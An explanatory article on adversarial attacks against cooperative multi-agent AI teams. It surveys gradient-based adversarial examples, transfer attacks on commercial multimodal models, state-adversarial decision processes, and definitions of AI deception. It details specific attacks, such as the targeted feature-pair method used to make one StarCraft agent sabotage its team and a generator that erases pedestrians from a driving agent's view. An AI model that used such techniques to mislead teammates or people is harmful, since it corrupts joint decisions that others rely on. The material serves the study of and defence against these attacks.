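# Adversarial machine learning as a model for how cooperative AI systems can be deceived into poor joint decisions

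## Background on adversarial examples and cooperating learners

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make trained models fail, and of how to build models that resist such attacks. Its best-known finding is that a change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it with high confidence, even when the classifier labeled the original correctly. An input changed slightly and deliberately to cause such an error is an adversarial example. The party that makes it is the adversary, and the model (or group of models) whose decision the adversary wants to spoil is the victim.

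Early research nearly always attacked a single model. But many AI systems work in groups, such as vehicles that share sensor data or language models that discuss a question and then vote. A group whose members share one goal is a cooperative team, and it is judged by its joint decision, the combination of actions or answers its members produce together. In 2021, Ted Fujimoto and Arthur Paul Pedersen first drew the analogy between a fooled classifier and a misled team for cooperative AI methods, connecting two bodies of research that had developed mostly separately.

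### Adversarial examples

People had been getting messages past spam filters for years before anyone worried about attacks on neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would produce a wrong label of their choice. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. This was surprising because a good classifier would be expected to give nearly identical images the same label. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable still left a classifier right about half the time, while deliberate changes roughly one-sixteenth as large made it wrong every time.

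Most later work turns the search around. It fixes in advance how much the adversary may change and asks whether any change within that limit succeeds. For a classifier f and an input x that f labels correctly, an adversarial example is an input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε  and  f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The expression on the left is the max norm, which is the largest change to any single feature. In an image, a feature is one colour value of one pixel. The limit ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the adversary change each one by at most 8. The definition assumes that such a small change does not alter the correct answer, which is usually but not always true.

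Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced adversarial inputs to the way weighted sums behave when they have many terms. For example, suppose a classifier with three features computes the score w·x and answers "yes" if the score is positive. With weights w = (2, −3, 4) and input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 = 0.2, so the answer is "yes". If an adversary can change each feature by at most 0.05, the most damaging move is to lower every feature with a positive weight and raise every feature with a negative one by that full amount. This gives x′ = (0.45, 0.45, 0.05) and a new score of 0.9 − 1.35 + 0.2 = −0.25, so the answer becomes "no". No feature moved by more than 0.05, yet the score fell by 0.45 because all three changes lowered it.

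In general, the score shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. The shift therefore grows with n even though the limit on each feature's change stays fixed. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights are about equal in size, their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 features, this makes random changes nearly 400 times weaker than the coordinated change.

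A neural network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks behave enough like one, close to a given input, for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label, and J for the loss, which training tries to minimize. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction to move each feature to increase the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves each feature by ε in that direction, in a single step. In the three-feature example, this yields the change worked out above. The attack takes one backward pass through the network, a calculation that training already performs. With ε = 0.25, on digits whose pixels range from 0 to 1, FGSM drove a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A change that large is tolerable only because the digits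 are nearly black and white. For GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier of the time, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label in one demonstration.

One big step can overshoot, since the network is only roughly linear. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeated the step many times at a small size α:

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)) ).

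After every step, the Clip operation moves any feature that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and keeps it within the valid range of colours. The attack ran for twenty iterations, with α set to one colour step and ε to 16. A closely related procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), usually starts from a random point within the ε limit and has become the standard attack in much of the literature.

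Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the adversary chooses a wrong label beforehand and lowers its loss by replacing y with that label and reversing the sign of the step. Kurakin and colleagues chose the label the network rated least likely, so that a dog was classified as an aeroplane, for example, instead of another breed of dog. They also showed that an adversary does not always need to tamper with the digital file. They printed their altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and found that the classifier still got a large fraction of the photographs wrong.

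All of these are test-time attacks, which target a trained model; a training-time attack interferes while the model is still learning. Computing the gradient requires the victim's parameters, so these attacks are also white-box. A black-box adversary, which lacks those parameters, can query the victim many times and estimate from its answers which changes help. It can also build the adversarial example on a different model whose parameters it knows and hope that the example also fools the victim.

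Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, and this transfer is probably their most important property for groups of models. When Szegedy and colleagues took examples made for one small digit network and fed them to a slightly smaller one, the second network misclassified 20.3% of them. The rate was 6.6% in the opposite direction. Random noise larger than either perturbation caused no errors in those two networks. Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by the same linear argument. Models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a perturbation direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in another. They also tested an ensemble of twelve networks, each trained from different random starting values. Its error rate was 91.1% on examples aimed at all twelve and 87.9% on examples aimed at just one. The ensemble offered hardly more protection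 than a single network because its members had much the same weakness.

As of 2026, transfer works against the largest commercial models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built images using only three public image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers), then showed them to ten commercial models that accept images, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. At a budget of 16/255, the models described the attackers' chosen scene instead of the one a person would see in 77.1% of cases on average. At 8/255, the rate was 47.7% on six of the models. The measure is somewhat subjective, because another language model judged whether each description was close enough to the target. But the attack is also difficult, because it is targeted and made without querying the models under attack. Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably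 help; on GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort raised the attack's success rate from 64% to 70%.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, got similar attacks to work with plain PGD. They point out that the attacked model still follows its rules and instructions, and gives an honest, helpful answer about an image it has misperceived. Training a model to be truthful does nothing to prevent this, and a truthful team member with a false observation will pass it on in good faith.

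Image classifiers hardened against attack do better, but they are still much less accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the July 2026 standings on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of attacks on every entry. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, but only 75.28% of attacked ones at a budget of 8/255. On the larger ImageNet collection, the figures are 78.80% and 62.12% at a budget of 4/255. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a different kind of network that scored almost the same on attacked CIFAR-10 images, at 74.97%. Some of the gap may never close, because *Adversarial Robustness Limits via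 Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people also fail on much of the attacked data that its best model got wrong, sometimes because the attack had ruined the picture while staying within the permitted budget.

### Cooperating learners

An image classifier learns from examples with the right answer attached. Reinforcement learning does without the answers. The learner, called an agent, finds itself in some situation or state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r (a number), and lands in a new state, over and over. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In the standard notation, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the agent should learn the policy with the highest expected return

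G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now is worth 7.29 today.

Many methods learn a policy indirectly, through action values. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Suppose the agent's current estimate of some Q(s, a) is 7. It takes the action, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state whose best action has an estimated value of 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the updated estimate of the return is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so training moves Q(s, a) from 7 towards 10. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network produces these estimates, and it is sensitive to small input changes, just as image classifiers are.

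The usual mathematical model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The name is worse than the thing. There are n agents and a world with a true state s that none of them sees in full. At each step:

- agent i receives its own observation oᵢ, a partial and possibly noisy view of the state;
- it chooses an action aᵢ by its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ), where τᵢ is the history of what this agent has itself observed and done;
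- the actions together form the joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, **a**);
- the whole team receives one shared reward R(s, **a**).

The goal is to find a set of policies that maximises the expected discounted sum of that single reward. No agent has a private interest, so in principle none has a reason to mislead another. The problem is hard because the agents must act well together on different information. Five agents with ten possible actions each have 100,000 joint actions at every step. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that, even for two agents, no algorithm can find the best policies in every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so researchers use methods that find good policies but not necessarily the best ones.

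A common way to find policies for cooperating agents is centralised training with decentralised execution. Training usually happens in a simulator, where the training program has access to the true state and to every agent's observations and actions. It can use this information to work out which agent's behaviour deserves credit for a reward given to the whole team. After deployment, each agent acts only on its own observations.

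QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues published in 2018, is the best-known method of this kind and a frequent victim in experiments on attacks. Every agent has a network that estimates its individual action values Qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ). During training, a further "mixing" network takes in the values of the actions that the agents chose and combines them into one team value, Q_tot. The training program compares Q_tot with the team's rewards, just as in the single-agent case, and the correction flows back through the mixing network to every agent. How much each agent's value counts may depend on the true state of the world, under one restriction:

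∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

In words, if one agent's value goes up, the team value may never go down.

A small case shows what the restriction buys. Say agent 1 values "left" at 1 and "right" at 3, agent 2 values "left" at 2 and "right" at 1, and the mixing network in this state computes Q_tot = 0.5·Q₁ + 2·Q₂. The four joint actions then have these team values:

| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
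|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: left | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Agent 1: right | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The best joint action is right for agent 1 and left for agent 2, which is also what each agent would pick from its own values alone. This always holds under the restriction, so the agents can find the joint action with the highest team value without communicating, and they don't need the mixing network after training.

In QMIX, an agent's ranking of its actions cannot depend on what its partners are doing at that moment. QMIX therefore cannot correctly represent a task in which two robots must push a crate in the same direction and either direction would work. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest value given what it has observed. The method itself has no step that compares the agents' observations or checks whether their choices fit together.

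Many of the experiments on attacking such teams use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built in 2019 on the strategy game StarCraft II. In each small battle, a separate agent with a limited field of view controls each soldier or vehicle on one side, and the game's software controls the opponents. The usual score is the share of battles the team wins. Scenarios have short names such as "3m", for three marines on each side.

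In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed cooperative AI as a field and gave it a deliberately narrow definition, AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, "to find ways to improve their joint welfare". They named four capabilities that agents need: understanding one another's beliefs and aims, communicating, making commitments that others can rely on, and building institutions such as norms or reputation systems. For example, a self-driving car that spots debris on the road has to tell the cars behind it, accurately and at once. Dafoe and colleagues expected much of the research to stay with agents whose interests coincide completely, as in a Dec-POMDP. They urged more work on mixed motives, where interests overlap only in part, because they saw problems of trust and deception arising there.

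## What changes when the target is a team instead of a classifier

Before testing a defence, researchers write down a threat model, a description of what the adversary wants, can do and knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could show that the defence had failed. A threat model for an image classifier takes a few lines. Each part of it has a counterpart for a cooperative team, but the counterparts are harder to define.

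| | Image classifier | Cooperative team |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One image | A stream of observations for each agent, and often messages and rewards too |
| Correct answer | One label | No single one, since several joint actions may be equally good |
| Loss | A wrong label | Team reward lost between the attack and the end of the task |
| Budget | Largest change to any pixel | Also the number of agents attacked and the number of steps |
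| Access | The model's parameters, or its answers to queries | Also the true state of the world, or a place in the team |

A hostile agent can take part in a team as an ordinary member, which has no parallel in image classification. Such an insider can mislead the others through its actions or messages, without tampering with any data.

### Wrong actions and lost reward

An adversary knows that an attack on a classifier has worked as soon as the label is wrong, but an agent that takes a different action may lose nothing. With the two crate-pushing robots, for example, an attack that makes one of them turn around leaves the crate where it is. An attack that makes both turn around changes twice as many actions but does no harm, because the crate moves the other way and the team still collects its full reward.

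*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. On the default settings, with one decision every 30 frames, the best strategy was a fixed sequence of moves that ignored the screen. False observations could not hurt this strategy, so the researchers had to make the starting position uncertain before an attack could work. An adversary therefore has to search for both the actions that reduce reward and the inputs that cause them. This is why a 2020 attack by Jieyu Lin and colleagues on StarCraft teams has two steps, one for each search.

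Time also matters. A misclassified image has no effect on the next image, but an agent's action changes the situation that it and its teammates face afterwards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proved a limit on the total damage for a single agent:

largest loss of return ≤ α · D,  where  α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max.

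R_max is the largest reward available in one step, γ is the discount factor, and D measures how far a permitted false observation can shift the agent's action probabilities (0 means not at all, 1 means completely). The limit is reassuring only when D is tiny. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while the agent's return cannot exceed 100. The formula then rules out a total loss only if no permitted false observation shifts the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point. Real losses may be much smaller than this worst case, but the limit grows quickly as the agent gives more weight to distant rewards.

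In a team, the harm also spreads between agents. Each agent's partners are part of its environment, and it learned to act alongside partners that behave in a certain way. If an adversary changes how one agent behaves, the others can get bad results even though the adversary has not tampered with their inputs.

### A worked example: the stag hunt

Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch a hare alone. Going for the stag counts as cooperating and going for the hare as defecting. In each cell of the table below, the first number is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

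| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 defects | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists usually write these payoffs as R = 4 for joint cooperation, T = 3 for defecting on a cooperator, P = 2 for joint defection and S = 0 for cooperating alone. Suppose agent 1 believes that agent 2 will cooperate with probability p. Its expected payoffs are

cooperate: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
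defect: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Cooperating is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3.

Suppose agent 1 starts with p = 0.70. It expects 2.80 from cooperating and 2.70 from defecting, so it cooperates. Agent 2 does the same, and together they earn 8. An adversary then lowers agent 1's belief to 0.65. Cooperating is now worth 2.60 and defecting 2.65, so agent 1 defects for an expected gain of 0.05. Agent 2's beliefs haven't changed, so it still cooperates and earns nothing, and the pair's total falls from 8 to 3.

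This resembles the three-feature classifier, where a small push moved a score past zero and changed the answer. But the classifier returns to the right answer as soon as the adversary stops, and the hunters may not. If agent 2 has seen agent 1 defect and expects it to happen again, it defects too, and the total settles at 4, half of what the pair would earn by cooperating. Even after a brief attack, the total can stay there for as long as they keep playing, because a hunter who returns to the stag alone gets 0 instead of 2.

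How fragile the pair is depends on what each agent is trying to maximise. Each hunter maximises its own payoff, so the pair is not quite the shared-reward team of a Dec-POMDP. If both agents received the total instead, cooperating would be worth 8p + 3(1 − p) to each of them and defecting 3p + 4(1 − p). Each should then cooperate whenever p is at least 1/6, so a drop from 0.70 to 0.65 would not change its decision. A shared reward makes this pair much less fragile, but it does not remove the threshold. In the crate task, where the reward is shared from the start, each robot should push left only if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely to push left. A belief near 50% is still easy to shift across that threshold.

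### Kinds of deception

An adversary could tip agent 1 over the line in several ways, which differ in the channel that carries the falsehood:

- False evidence is a change to what the victim senses. An altered camera image could hide the partner who is already waiting near the stag.
- Misleading conduct is behaviour from which the victim draws the wrong conclusion. A hostile hunter might wander towards the hares for a while, and every sensor would report this correctly.
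- A false message is an untrue report from another agent, such as "your partner has gone after a hare".
- False feedback corrupts the rewards or data from which the victim learns. If agent 1's records put the payoff from a shared stag at 3.8 instead of 4, cooperating at p = 0.70 seems to be worth only 2.66, and the agent defects with its belief about its partner unchanged.
- A false argument offers reasons for a wrong conclusion, possibly starting from facts that the victim accepts. It matters mostly for language models, which can change their answer after reading someone else's reasoning.

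Which defences can work depends largely on the channel the attack uses. A filter for altered images will not detect a hostile hunter who really did walk towards the hares, because the images of the hunter are unaltered.

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, sorts failures among several AI systems into categories. One covers both spoofing, where an opponent manufactures false evidence, and filtering, where it hides true evidence. A trader who posts orders and quickly cancels them is spoofing, and one who trades privately to hide the deal is filtering. Another category, goal co-option, covers opponents who control the computer that the victim runs on and can rewrite its goal or output. This can ruin a joint decision without misleading anyone. Manheim also includes failures with no adversary, such as the two pricing programs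 on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book was listed for tens of millions of dollars. A bad joint outcome alone therefore doesn't prove that someone deceived the team.

In all five channels, the victim comes to believe something false and acts on it. Causing such a belief is a workable definition of deception for measuring harm to a team, and it does not require looking inside the victim. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) counts an agent as believing a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement was false.

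Many researchers also require intent. A definition proposed by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues in 2023, and restated by Sahbane and colleagues, requires that the deceiver intentionally causes the victim's decision, that the victim has a false belief, and that the deceiver does not share that belief. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it can defend or retreat. An opponent sees only this move and would like to attack a weak army but not a strong one. The army gets 2 points if the opponent does not attack and 1 point for choosing the move that suits it, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the weak army also defends, so the opponent believes it is strong and does not attack. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat and get 3 points instead of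 2. It therefore defends in order to prevent an attack, which meets the definition's requirement of intent as well as its other two conditions.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a program that flips two coins to show that intent is much harder to establish than a misleading result. One coin determines whether the program announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other determines whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time the combination looks like a cover-up, although nothing in the program favours misleading anyone. *AI Deception*, a 2025 survey, does not require intent but still requires that the false belief lead the victim to do something that benefits the deceiver.

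The difference matters for teams because members pass falsehoods along. A vehicle whose camera has been fooled may warn the others about an obstacle that is not there. It believes the warning, so it does not deceive anyone in Ward's sense, but the others brake just as hard as they would if it were lying. A definition based on effects captures that damage. Intent matters later, when the team has to decide whether to repair a member or exclude it.

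Withholding information differs from deception when it only leaves the victim uncertain. If agent 2 says nothing about its plans, agent 1 keeps its estimate of 0.70. But if somebody deletes the records of successful hunts and keeps the failures, agent 1's belief ends up too low even though every remaining record is true. Manheim calls this filtering, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise counts strategic omissions and true statements as deception if they produce a false belief. Extortion, which can work on agents that are still learning, needs no false belief, because the victim gives in to a threat it correctly expects the other side to carry out.

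### When an adversary controls what agents see

False evidence has the best-developed theory of these channels. Zhang and colleagues formalized it in 2020 as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the adversary sees the true state s and chooses a false state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), which serves as the perturbation budget. The agent picks its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the environment applies that action to s. Similarly, a tampered GPS shows a driver the wrong street without changing where the car is.

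Ordinary models of partial observability, such as Dec-POMDPs, fix the chance of each misleading observation in advance, so they cannot represent an adversary that studies the agent's policy and picks whichever observation hurts it most. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, every policy has a most damaging adversary. The adversary faces an ordinary decision problem in which its reward is the agent's loss.

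The agent's side of the problem is less well behaved. Zhang and colleagues showed this with an example that has three states and two actions. In state 1, action 2 earns a reward of 1 and action 1 earns 0. In states 2 and 3, the rewards are swapped. The adversary can report any state to the agent. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so an agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of 100.

| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
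|---|---|---|---|
| Right action in each state, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same policy, under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random action, under attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always action 1, under attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2, under attack | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |

The policy that was perfect without an attack earns nothing, because the adversary reports state 2 in state 1 and state 1 everywhere else. Choosing actions at random does better, since false reports can't influence the choice. Without an adversary, a decision process of this kind always has a policy that is best from every state, but here no policy is. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must take action 1 there whatever it sees. Because the adversary can make state 1 look the same as the others, the agent must then take action 1 in state 1 too, where it earns 0 and a random policy would earn 50.

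Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, extended the model to teams. Each agent has its own adversary, so teammates can receive different false observations of the same situation. The agents share one reward, which the adversaries try to minimize. Han and colleagues proved that for teams too, there is not always a joint policy that is best from every state.

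They then tried a weaker goal, a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. They wanted one that holds in every state while each agent prepares for the worst false observations, but this may not exist either. The agents and adversaries do have an equilibrium in any single state. However, equilibria for different states may require different actions, and an agent that cannot tell those states apart has to pick one action for both.

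What always exists, if there are finitely many states and actions, is a policy with the best worst-case return on average over the starting states:

max over π of min over χ of Σ Pr(s₀) · V(s₀; π, χ).

Here π is the team's joint policy, χ is the adversaries' joint policy, and V is the team's expected return from starting state s₀. In the three-state example, always taking action 1 averages 66.7 and beats random choice if all starting states are equally likely, but random choice is better if the agent starts in state 1 more than half the time. Because the objective averages over starting states, the designer has to know or guess how often each one will occur, and a team tuned for the wrong frequencies may do badly from the state it actually starts in.

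Han and colleagues measured how much false observations reduced reward in a simulated task where three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. Agents trained with MADDPG, a common method that uses centralised training, had an average reward of −388.6 without interference, −487.7 with random noise and −537.6 with trained adversaries. Noise alone did two-thirds as much damage as the adversaries, whereas it does far less to image classifiers. One likely reason is that the agents observe only a few positions and speeds, which leaves few features across which a coordinated change can add up. The result also somewhat understates the damage adversaries can do, because these adversaries had trained against different agents.

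All of these policies are memoryless: each agent acts only on what it sees at that moment. An agent with a memory might notice that the reports are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory would restore a policy that is best from every state, and Kaplowitz and colleagues proved in September 2026, using the same three-state world, that it does not. To earn anything from state 1, the agent must at some point try action 2, say after seeing "state 1" ten times in a row. But if the agent starts in state 3, an adversary can also report "state 1" ten times. The agent has the same memories in both cases, so it tries action 2 in state 3 as well and loses reward that it would have earned by sticking to action 1. Since a single agent is a team of one, this result also shows that memory cannot guarantee such a policy for teams in general.

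Memory can still increase or reduce the damage an attack does. In the modified Freeway game, with twelve decisions and two possible starting screens, the agent's expected score was 0.857 without an attack. It fell to 0.759 when neither side had a memory, but only to 0.817 when both did. In another small game, built for the purpose, memory on both sides lowered the agent's expected reward from 0.25 to 0, because the adversary could fit its lies to the agent's first move. Kaplowitz and colleagues also showed that an optimal policy against the worst-case adversary exists when the probabilities of the starting states are known, and gave the first algorithm for approximating it when both sides have memory. Every two extra steps made the computation 20 to 30 times slower. It would be harder still for a team, because its members remember different things and can combine their memories only by sending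 messages, which an adversary may also be able to falsify.

### Whether small budgets describe real attackers

Han and colleagues kept each adversary within a small max-norm distance of the true state, a rule that comes from research on image classifiers. Researchers have disputed for years whether real attackers obey any such rule. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past automatic detection, and their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice, because shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but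 counts as a large change for most images.

Carlini and colleagues accepted much of this a year later, and Ian Goodfellow was an author of both papers. They agreed that small-norm attacks match real threats poorly, but defended them as a way to measure worst cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion tries, while an adversary searching for it may find it. They also argued that a model that cannot withstand small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

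Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that language models have made it harder. An attack on an image has to stay close to the original, because if it turns a cat into a dog, "dog" is the correct label. A dangerous answer from a language model is wrong whatever the prompt was, so there is no obvious limit on how much an attacker may change the prompt. Rando and colleagues still want to keep simple budgets. They recommend that researchers who want to understand attacks scientifically choose narrow problems with clear rules, and that those who want to expose real dangers say so and be judged by that goal.

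A model that withstands small-norm perturbations can still be vulnerable to newer attacks. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) observes that the best defences for agents that rely on camera images worked because standard attacks hardly changed what the images showed. Even at a budget of 15/255, the pedestrians in a driving scene stayed where they were, and a defence could remove the noise. The paper's own attack, SHIFT, uses an image generator to produce a realistic scene with a different meaning. One version removes the pedestrians from the crossing. Another shows the car a consistent but imaginary drive in which it has already passed the crossing. SHIFT cut agents' rewards by more than half in several environments and defeated every defence tested, including those that had held up against norm-bounded attacks. However,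 the attacker must know the true state at every moment, the victim's policy and its defences.

This result supports both Carlini and colleagues, who said that failing a small-norm test is strong evidence of weakness, and Gilmer, who objected that passing one is poor evidence of safety. For teams, the norm is also limited because it applies naturally only to sensor readings. There is no obvious distance between an honest argument and a misleading one, or between a loyal teammate's behaviour and an insider's, so the attacker's budget for those channels has to be measured another way, such as by the number of hostile members or false messages.

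Teams may also have an advantage over Sun and colleagues' single agents, because a second agent can provide another view of the same scene. SHIFT makes each false image agree with what the victim saw before, but a second vehicle on the other side of the crossing would still see the pedestrians. To fool both vehicles, the adversary would have to alter both views so that they agree. The second view helps only if the vehicles compare what they see, which QMIX agents, for example, do not.

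## False observations fed to one teammate

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a team can make up for the mistakes of one misled member. They falsified the observations of a single agent in a five-agent StarCraft team trained with QMIX. The other four agents received accurate observations and kept their trained policies. The researchers chose the victim in advance, reasoning that an intruder in a distributed system may get into one machine without reaching the rest.

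They named three obstacles to reusing attacks on single agents:

- The cost of a wrong action is hard to estimate. QMIX's mixing network learns to value the team's situation when every agent takes its best action, so its estimates become unreliable once one agent misbehaves. Part of the calculation also picks out a maximum, which blocks the use of gradients.
- Wrong actions do not always reduce the team's reward, as with the two robots that push a crate the other way.
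- The observations have few features. The victim in this experiment saw only 96 numbers, so many small changes cannot add up to nearly as much as they do in an image.

### Finding the most harmful action

Lin and colleagues avoided the first two obstacles by using reinforcement learning. Because the teammates' policies are fixed, the adversary can treat them as part of the environment. It then solves an ordinary single-agent problem with the goal reversed, searching for the victim policy that gives the team the lowest expected return. The adversary learns from whole games which of the victim's actions most reduce the team's return, without needing a gradient of the team's value.

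To see how much harm a single agent could do, Lin and colleagues first controlled the victim's actions directly. They compared the learned policy with simpler rules over 500 games each:

| Victim's actions | Average team reward | Team win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest team value, according to the mixing network | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest value, according to the victim's own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
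| Learned adversarial policy | 9.39 | 0% |

Even random behaviour by one agent was enough to make the team lose nearly every game. Each side has the same five units, so the team probably can't spare even one useful fighter. The comparison doesn't include a run in which the victim stands still, so it is unclear how much of the harm comes from the victim sabotaging its team and how much from the team being one fighter short.

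The recorded games suggest that the victim's absence matters a lot. Under the learned policy, the victim left its team at the start and hid until the others were almost defeated. It then walked towards the enemy and died. It only sometimes lured teammates along.

### Inducing that action

The second step alters the victim's observation so that the victim chooses the harmful action. Plain FGSM did this badly. The team still won 28.7% of its games, compared with 3.4% when the victim acted at random.

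FGSM is untargeted here, so it pushes the agent away from its best action without steering it towards a bad one. Suppose the agent values shooting at 5.0, stepping aside for a better shot at 4.9 and running away at 1.0. If FGSM makes shooting look worse, the agent steps aside and the team loses almost nothing. An agent that picks at random does worse, because it runs away a third of the time. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same pattern in StarCraft, where agents with falsified observations fell back on second-best actions that sometimes still worked.

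Lin and colleagues therefore used targeted attacks. An iterative version of FGSM cut the win rate to 7.33%. They lowered it further by adapting the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only the few features that most favour the target action.

In StarCraft, changing a single feature often moves the values of all actions in the same direction. Better health, for instance, raises the value of almost every action. The adapted attack therefore changes features in pairs. For example, raising one feature might add 0.5 to the value of retreating and 0.2 to the combined value of the other actions, while raising a second feature subtracts 0.2 and 0.4. Neither change alone makes retreating more valuable and the other actions less valuable, but together they add 0.3 to the value of retreating and subtract 0.2 from the combined value of the others. The attack repeats this with new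 pairs until the victim picks the target action. It starts with small changes and tries larger ones if those fail.

The adversary still can't induce some harmful actions because the victim values them far below its best action. Lin and colleagues added a penalty λ·d² to the adversary's training loss, where d is the gap between the victim's values for its best action and for the target action. The adversary then chooses targets with a large gap only when they would greatly reduce the team's reward.

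The full attack reduced the average reward from 20 to 9.4 and the win rate from 98.9% to 0%. (The 98.9% comes from the paper's abstract; its table of results has 99.8%.) The false observations gave the adversary nearly complete control over one agent, since they reduced the reward by 10.62, almost as much as the 10.65 lost when the same policy controlled that agent directly.

That result depended on how far the attack could move the features, because a very harmful target action is of little use if the adversary can't get the victim to choose it. When Lin and colleagues fixed the size of each change at 0.1, the team won 81% of its games against the learned policy with the penalty, but only 2% when the attack aimed for the action the victim valued least.

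### Whether the change was small

Lin and colleagues measured the attack by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all features. It averaged 8.33 across 96 features, each ranging from −1 to 1. If spread evenly, this would be a change of 0.087 per feature, or 4.3% of the range, which falls between two common limits for attacks on images, 8/255 (3.1%) and 16/255 (6.3%).

But JSMA spreads its changes unevenly. Moving four features across their full range would add up to 8, close to the average of 8.33, and would give the victim a very different picture of the battle. Many of the perturbations were also close to zero, so others must have been well above that average.

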